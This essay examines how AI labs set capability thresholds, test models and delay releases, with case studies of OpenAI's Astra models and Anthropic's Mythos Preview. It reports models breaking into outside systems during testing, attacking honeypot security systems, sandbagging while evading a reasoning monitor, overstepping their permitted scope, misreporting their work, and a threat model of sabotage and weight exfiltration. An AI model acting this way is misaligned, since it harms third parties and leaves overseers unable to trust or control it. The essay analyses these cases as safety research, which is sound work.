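A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, can be applied without testing the model. The developer knows the approximate figure in advance, so the limit can stop a model before it is trained. Governments already use compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models above 10²⁶, but neither law requires a pause at its threshold.

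Compute is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, a model trained at a fixed compute limit two years from now would be as strong as one that needs eight times as much compute today. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks such gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A fixed limit would not account for these gains, and it would also stop a large model even if it were harmless. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead used compute to decide when to test again.

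Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's reasoning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own perplexity scores on a logarithmic scale, where lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8.

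Perplexity reflects the efficiency gains that a compute limit ignores, but it measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph, because nearly all the progress between them came from training after that stage. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have permitted almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that one limit would also be difficult to apply to all developers, because they measure perplexity on different texts.

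### Incidents and misaligned behaviour

Some failures become visible only when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models taking a cyberattack test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led OpenAI to halt the riskiest work in its research clusters, even though the company had not yet placed any model at the Critical level.

An incident can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, including a fault in the test itself. But by then some harm has already happened, and with a more capable model it might be irreversible. An incident also can't trigger a pause unless someone notices it. Before the break-in, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier RL runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

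OpenAI has since adopted a small-scale version of the rule. If its monitoring system identifies a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. As in the strong precautionary principle, the burden of proof is on those who want to continue, but a mistaken pause does little harm because it stops only one activity.

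Developers can also look for misaligned behaviour before it causes an incident. After the break-in, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model faces a very hard task and can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Tests like these can catch worsening behaviour even in a model with no new abilities.

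Safety tests can miss bad behaviour in a model that recognises it is being tested. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests and current auditing methods to become less reliable. A good result for one version may not carry over to the next. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it was meant to replace.

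Misbehaviour alone would also trigger pauses too easily, since a weak model that tries to cheat can do little damage. It makes more sense to tolerate less misbehaviour as models become more capable. Amodei has suggested checkpoints that work this way. A model that reached a set level of ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

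### Dangers missing from the list

The main objection to capability thresholds is that they cover only dangers someone has already imagined. OpenAI's perplexity figures partly support this objection. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

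OpenAI had partly foreseen the dangers that caused trouble in 2026. It listed cyberattack as a danger in 2023, long before a model reached the Critical level. In 2025 it also named "Undermining Safeguards" and "Long-range Autonomy" as research areas because they might lead to severe harm, but it set no thresholds for them because they did not yet meet its criteria. The model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions during internal use in 2026 fits both descriptions.

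Developers can add dangers to their lists, and OpenAI's (2023) framework included a process for identifying unknown risks. But this helps only if they add a danger before a model poses it. Karnofsky's list relies partly on proxies. He uses the ability to automate AI research as an early warning of what AI might do in other fields. Some safeguards also help against dangers that nobody has named. For example, isolating a model from the internet because it is good at cyberattacks also makes it harder for the model to cause other kinds of harm outside the company.

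A more demanding reply is to make stopping the default. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents for frontier RL runs works this way, since it applies whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But the people who write the documents can overlook the same dangers as the people who write a list. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's proposal for a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before powerful new models help to build their successors. This wait does not depend on anyone foreseeing the danger, but it would delay harmless models too, and a danger could stay hidden for longer than 90 days.

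General measures such as compute and perplexity have the same advantage and a similar drawback. They may be more useful for deciding when to look for new dangers than when to halt. If a model reached a level on one of these measures at which surprises seemed likely, its developer could keep its use restricted while evaluators searched for abilities not on the list.

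## What should a lab do when it cannot tell how dangerous a model is?

Several times since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had a model that might have reached a capability threshold, but no test could settle whether it had. Each time, the company assumed that the model had the dangerous ability and added safeguards to match.

Under a plain if-then commitment, a lab strengthens its safeguards when somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that under its policy, stronger protections applied both when a model had reached a threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. This moves the burden of proof from the people who suspect a danger to the people who want to run the model with fewer safeguards.

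The change matters partly because developers test their own models. If safeguards depend on proof of danger, a developer can avoid them by testing less. If safeguards apply by default, they stay in place when testing is poor, so a developer who wants to remove them has a reason to test well.

The choice of default can also determine how a lab interprets a test score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below the experts' 80%, but it refused to answer many of them. A refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raises Astra's score to 90%.

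### What a clean result proves

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The tests detect the ability in 70% of the models that have it and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and the tests would catch 140 of them and miss 60. All 800 harmless models would pass, so 60 of the 860 models that passed, or about 7%, would be dangerous.

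The tests have reduced the chance of danger by about two-thirds, which is useful, but 7% is a long way from ruling out something like a biological weapon. How much doubt remains depends on the starting chance as well as on the tests:

| Chance of danger before testing | Tests catch 70% | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 7% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
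| 50% | 23% | 9% | 1% |

A developer who starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and wants to get below 1% needs tests that catch at least 96% of dangerous models. A second test that also catches 70% would reduce the chance from 7% to about 2%, but only if the two tests' misses are independent. If both miss a danger for the same reason, for instance because the model is hiding what it can do, the second test adds almost nothing.

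In practice, nobody knows the starting chance or the share of dangerous models a test catches. The starting chance is a judgement, and measuring the share caught would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. A developer can still use the calculation to work out what someone would have to believe before ruling out a danger.

### Safety margins

A clean test result also goes out of date as the model improves. Developers deal with this by acting well before a model becomes dangerous and by testing often enough that it cannot go from clearly safe to dangerous between tests.

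Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with tests meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and the next test would come at 396, before the model became dangerous. If the tests were eightfold apart, the next one would come at 792, when the model would already be dangerous.

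Models can improve after training, through better prompts and tools, so the policy also called for a test every three months. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a replacement policy that calls for public reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

A safety margin that looks comfortable in one quarterly test could disappear by the next. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores for "capture the flag" contests, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

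The margin must also allow for abilities that a test fails to bring out. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because a longer run, better prompts or extra training might reveal more. In one trial under expert supervision, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke out of a hardened browser. If the experts had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. That browser version lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

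### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could not tell whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below that threshold, although it had improved on some related tasks. Opus 4 did clearly better, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

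Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block help with biological weapons. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. It protected the weights with more than 100 security measures, such as requiring two people to authorise access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are so large that this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft. Anthropic had started preparing these protections before it knew whether its next model would need them, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

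Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can research a subject online and operate a web browser, and treated it as High in biology, though the evidence was mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. The agent scored below experts on finding faults in laboratory procedures. Seven specialists who tried it for several hours thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but some of its mistakes could have set an attacker back by months.

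OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It argued that earlier models had been close to High, and that several small gains could together push a model past that threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one might never see an increase large enough to cause concern.

The agent refused requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for expert review, as Fortune (2025) reported. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the early classification as an example for other developers. But assuming that a model is dangerous achieves little if the safeguards are weak, and *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary that appeared the following week, objected that OpenAI had not said whether it met its own High standard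 for security and that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim.

In December 2025 OpenAI extended the assumption to models it had not yet tested, planning as though each new one could be High in cybersecurity capability. This gave it time to prepare refusals, monitoring and special access for people who defend computer networks.

OpenAI first treated a model that way in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required the ability to discover useful flaws, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches each of these three skills with a test. A model that fails one of the tests probably lacks something it would need for such an attack. A model that passes all three might still fail against a defended network, because the tests are easier than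 a real attack, but OpenAI can no longer rule out that it is High.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87% on the test for that skill, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. When a model is near a threshold, a difference this small can determine which safeguards it gets.

### Astra and its release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert advice.

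OpenAI tightened security around Astra before the model's final classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It began moving work on Astra into isolated environments with limited access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights. It also required automated monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model used tools, and estimated that this took about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI stopped work that did not yet meet these requirements, and some training stayed on hold until late August.

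The company's own framework seems to require more than this. For a Critical model, OpenAI promised in 2025 to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard. Whether a partial halt was enough therefore depends on whether the controls OpenAI introduced in August count as a Critical standard, and whether the promise applied before the classification was final.

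OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, but the evidence was mixed. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser and operating-system attacks that OpenAI's own experts supervised deserve more weight, because a working attack proves the model has the ability even if other attempts fail. They are still a small sample for a threshold that refers to "many" such systems.

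By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it accepted that the model was dangerous without safeguards. It based the release on the claim that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and set out the evidence in an internal report.

OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its cyberdefence programme, and planned to release it to paying users and outside developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most users got a version that rarely helps with attacks. When OpenAI asked this version to build demonstrations of how an attacker could exploit a flaw, it completed 2.4% of the tasks. The version reserved for vetted defenders completed 92%, because defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first.

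OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model. The monitors can pause or end a task if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions. They run while the model is working, so some harm may happen before they interrupt a task. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work too.

It is hard to show that safeguards are sufficient, just as it is hard to show that a model is harmless, because testers can miss problems. Four outside companies looked for ways to trick Astra into giving forbidden help and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. That is reassuring, but OpenAI's own searches did find new tricks that produced help with attacks, and the company added defences against them.

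### Why ruling out is getting harder

Many tests have become too easy. Once nearly every new model does well on a test, a high score does little to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose an easy test flags 95% of dangerous models but also 60% of harmless ones. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, being flagged raises that chance to only about 28%.

Anthropic was in roughly this position with biological risks. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are available by the time such a study finishes.

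Anthropic concluded that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". When it was unsure whether a model had crossed one, it could still add safeguards. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and its uncertainty was a weak argument for that.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. It has retired two cybersecurity tests for the High level and may retire two of its four biology tests for that level. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, it still treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

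With harder tests, it can be difficult to know what score should count as dangerous. To check whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI used four tests of skills related to designing new biological threats, such as predicting how well a virus would enter cells. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary, and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so the conclusion that Astra is not Critical is only as reliable as the thresholds.

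A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI said it probably could not reliably catch this behaviour if a model tried it.

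Astra was following instructions in these experiments, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. But the possibility that a model could hide its abilities weakens every clean result. If hidden abilities cut the detection rate in the first example from 70% to 35%, the chance of danger after a clean result would be 14% instead of 7%. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by using a high estimate of what the model could have scored if it had tried, but only after someone suspects that it held back.

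### Does the rule stop everything?

Because no test can reduce the chance of danger to zero, critics can object that a developer who took the rule literally would never release another frontier model, or even finish training one. This is a practical worry in biology, where the evidence is ambiguous. If OpenAI had treated "not ruled out" as a reason to halt, it would have stopped in July 2025 and might still be waiting for better laboratory studies.

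Defenders of the rule can reply that it sets a starting assumption and leaves open what to do about it. A developer can add safeguards first and halt only if they are not enough. Suppose the chance of danger after a clean result is still 7%, and releasing a harmless model brings a gain of 100. Suppose also that safeguards reduce this gain to 90 but prevent 80% of the loss from a dangerous model. The table gives the average outcome for two sizes of loss.

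| Choice | Loss of 1,000 if dangerous | Loss of 10,000 if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release without extra safeguards | 23 | −607 |
| Release with safeguards | 70 | −56 |
| Do not release | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the model with safeguards is best if the loss is the smaller one, but the same safeguards leave too much risk if it is the larger one, so holding the model back is then best. Whether the rule leads to a halt therefore depends on how bad the harm would be and how much of it the safeguards prevent.

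Anthropic and OpenAI released all the models described here with extra safeguards, which made them less useful to legitimate users. In tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, Astra refused 83% of harmful requests, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also answered fewer harmless requests (95%, compared with 99%). A biologist might find that annoying, but having no model at all would be a much greater loss.

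This reply works only while adequate safeguards are available. Anthropic reported that its level 3 protections were affordable, but that one company might be unable to provide those needed at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for those levels, but decided this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Before it had built a model at any of those levels, it dropped its promise to pause.

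## Why test how far a model can go before being ready to release it?

A company that may not be able to build safeguards in time has good reason to learn early what its next model can do. One way is to leave time between training a model and releasing it. While few people have access, the company finds out the most the model can do, then decides what safeguards it needs and how long to hold it back.

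Nobody can reliably tell from a smaller model which dangerous abilities a larger one will have, so the developer eventually has to build the larger one to find out. Safeguards also take time, and some of the most useful protection, such as fixes to other companies' software, is outside the developer's control. A developer that first measures a model's limits in the week of its launch must either release it with whatever safeguards exist or disappoint customers by postponing at the last moment. If it tests months earlier, it can use that time to work on safeguards, and any further delay will be based on evidence about an actual model.

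Suppose software companies need five months with a powerful model to find and fix the worst flaws in their software, and an equally capable model will be freely available in eight. If the developer recognises at once that its model can find these flaws and shares it with the companies, they finish three months early. If its tests miss this ability for four months, the companies finish a month late. Early testing therefore helps only if the tests are good enough to detect the ability.

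### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Without it, a test shows only how the model behaved under one set of conditions, and an attacker would try others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, describes how evaluators tried to find the most the model could do in tests of chemical and biological risk. They tested several copies saved during training, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. They gave the models search and research tools, let them reason at length, and studied failed attempts to write better prompts. They reported the highest score any copy achieved. This may overstate what a model typically does, but for this purpose overstating is safer than understating. Trials with human experts take longer, so Anthropic ran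 them on an earlier copy and used the automated scores to check that it was about as capable as the later ones.

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, giving it a little extra training on the kind of task in the test. A thief who stole the weights could do the same. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined improvements that take little computing power, including fine-tuning and better prompts and tools. Most of them raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. One such improvement could use up most of the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

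Repeated attempts also make a large difference. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program breaks into a computer. It helps less with growing a virus, because someone following a model's instructions cannot easily try 100 versions.

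A weak test can be worse than none if it leads a developer to relax its safeguards. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and was not confident it had caught them all.

A model may also hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. One of OpenAI's monitoring researchers was "very worried" that Astra did this on safety-related tasks, according to the newsletter Transformer. The biology results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, show how hard it is to tell whether a model is sandbagging. It scored slightly lower than Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thinks the model probably recognized that it was being tested and did worse because of it. The two evaluators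 may also have measured different skills.

Fine-tuning is a partial remedy for sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the hidden ability without the password. Evaluators would struggle to use this method for the abilities they know least about, which are those that no human expert can demonstrate or grade.

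### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI tried an early form of this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so in February it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

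In the meantime OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Readers in a Cornell University study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had by then built and published their own copy of the full model, so the delay had gained about six months at most.

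People still disagree about the lesson of the GPT-2 release. In 2025 Miles Brundage, who had been OpenAI's policy lead, accused the company of "rewriting history" in its blog post that discussed the release. He argued that the post leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The lack of misuse does not show that OpenAI was wrong to wait, because nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the model.

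OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for longer. It finished training the model in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more requests. By OpenAI's measure, the released version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content.

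The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model was ineffective at this, but the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. Within three weeks of the release, outside programmers published tools such as Auto-GPT, which let the model split a goal into steps and pursue them online. These tools did not make GPT-4 dangerous, but they showed how quickly outsiders would try set-ups that a small testing team had little time to explore.

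Microsoft revealed that its Bing chatbot had run on an early version of GPT-4 for the five weeks before the official release, so the public also had some early access. A developer's private testing period can end early if a business partner has its own launch date.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Mythos Preview then proved able to find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build working attacks on them without human help.

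On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to selected organisations through a cyberdefence programme called Project Glasswing, and limited its use to cybersecurity. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. It expected other developers, possibly including less careful ones, to have models with similar abilities before long.

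Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, because the company judged that catastrophic risks were low overall. It also thought, though with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after general release. Testing gave the company a reason to delay that the policy had not anticipated. This is an advantage of exploring a model's limits broadly instead of checking only whether it has crossed a set threshold.

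The developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that limiting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and the people who maintain that software needed time to prepare.

The general public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from attacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information. It also gave a limited group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved, given that it had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

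A wait that short could mean that Anthropic built good safeguards quickly, or that it lowered its standard for release. The product page for a later version, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, shows that the safeguards can leave a model almost as useful for science. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But these scores don't measure how well the safeguards resist a determined attacker.

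Results on the same page suggest that the benefit of withholding a model can be short-lived. On a cyberattack test, Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's other line of models, scored 67.6% without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for a few vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Defenders who get a strong model first need to use that time before such abilities become common.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

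OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of the model's behaviour. It was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is done. But Digital Trends reported that it was more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permitted scope.

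Customers kept the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what caused the problems and to reward the correct behaviour in further training. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents as the replacement.

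The new version was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work. Its results on most alignment tests were about the same, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, a milder version of the dishonesty that had contributed to GPT-6.1's failure. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores from a stronger model mean safety is falling behind, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

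The delay still did some good. OpenAI found the faults before millions of people were relying on the model, and it did not release a version that had clearly become worse. It used the seven weeks to bring the model's behaviour back to roughly its earlier level, which may be the most a short delay can achieve when nobody fully understands the cause.

### Dangers before release

The most serious objection is that a developer has to create a dangerous model to test it, and so takes on the pre-release risks that METR warned about. Elicitation adds to the danger because it requires a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and tools that make that copy more effective. Several of the 2026 accidents happened during this kind of testing.

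Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers how Mythos Preview might cause harm from inside the company. The model could do safety research poorly without anyone noticing, or alter particular results. It could hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt the data used to train them. It might copy its weights to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. Anthropic had not let the model manage access controls, but it would have had the opportunity to do most of these things.

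Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It saw no sign that the model had dangerous long-term goals, and considered it the best-aligned model it had released. Anthropic based this partly on the huge scale at which people had used earlier models, reasoning that such use would probably have revealed any hidden goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than usual. A withheld model also gets much less outside use, so this evidence is weaker while the developer is still deciding whether to release it.

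Defenders of early exploration can reply that withholding a model does not make it easier to steal. The weights are stored on the developer's computers whether or not customers can use the model, and keeping it private at least prevents customers from misusing it. The extra danger comes from building the model before security is ready, so this reply works only for a developer that secures its systems first. However, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but it considered the same standard of care inadequate for much stronger models.

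### The developer's private advantage

An unreleased model can also help its developer build the next one. Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, producing data and training other models, sometimes with little human involvement. If such a model made research 25% faster and the developer kept it private for six months, the developer would gain six weeks of progress over rivals without one. Delaying release to give society more time could therefore bring an even more capable model sooner.

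Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. It was less confident that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold than it had been for any previous model.

Releasing the model would not solve the problem, since rivals could then use it to speed up their own research. A developer concerned about pace would have to limit its own use as well. A 24-hour review before wide internal use is a modest step in that direction. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports OpenAI's Jain as saying that the company wants development to be safe internally but has an "extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A higher bar for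 release makes sense for a danger such as misuse by criminals, who are mostly outside the company, but less sense for a model that exceeds its authority, because agents inside a laboratory may be working on the code and data for the model's successor.

Outsiders cannot easily judge any of this while the model is private. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced its decision. Anthropic then published a detailed safety report, its first on a model that was not generally available. It had also let outside groups and government bodies test the model. It removed some passages from the public version of its alignment report to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets, and planned to show them to some external reviewers. Anthropic disclosed much more than a company has to about an ordinary unfinished product, though critics have disputed its reporting on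 Mythos. Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra drew largely on interviews and statements from OpenAI.

### Who gets early access

Giving a powerful model to a few organisations can be unfair to everyone else. Several of the first Glasswing partners were among the world's richest companies, and some compete with firms that had no access. A government or business outside the group might have equally important systems to protect. Partners could also learn about flaws in widely used software before the people who depend on it do.

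The best defence of this arrangement is that repairs to shared software protect people who never use the model. If Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, its customers benefit once they install the update, and the same is true of the open-source software that businesses build into their products. Anthropic let partners scan their own systems and open-source code, and promised to share what it learned. It also restricted partners to cybersecurity work, which was meant to stop them from using the model for a general commercial advantage.

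Access widened fairly quickly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that in June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Security teams and life scientists could later apply through verification programmes. Price remained a barrier for anyone without free credits. Anthropic charged $125 per million tokens (fragments of words) produced by Mythos Preview, although Mythos 5 was cheaper at $50.

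A developer does not always control who can use its model. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval. Defenders in other countries may be unable to count on early access, even if the developer wants to include them.

### Learning from smaller models first

A more cautious developer could train a series of smaller models and use them to forecast what a large model could do. Small training runs are cheap, and a model that lacks a dangerous ability is hardly worth stealing. The developer could then improve its security before building anything stronger.

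Predicting from models trained with less compute works well for some measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss, its average error in predicting text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. They fitted those models' losses to the formula *L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, where *L* is the loss and *C* is training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows, but never below *c*. OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute.

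Other abilities did not follow the trend. In a test called "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so a simple forecast would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

Dangerous tasks are especially hard to forecast because many of them have a long sequence of steps. Suppose an attack takes 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed:

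| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

If successive models improve gradually at each step of an attack, an evaluator who records only complete attacks would see almost no success from the first model and frequent success from the last. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities appear sudden because of this kind of scoring. If they are right, developers can get earlier warnings by measuring each step separately. But developers still have to know what the steps are, and a model may carry out the attack in a different way.

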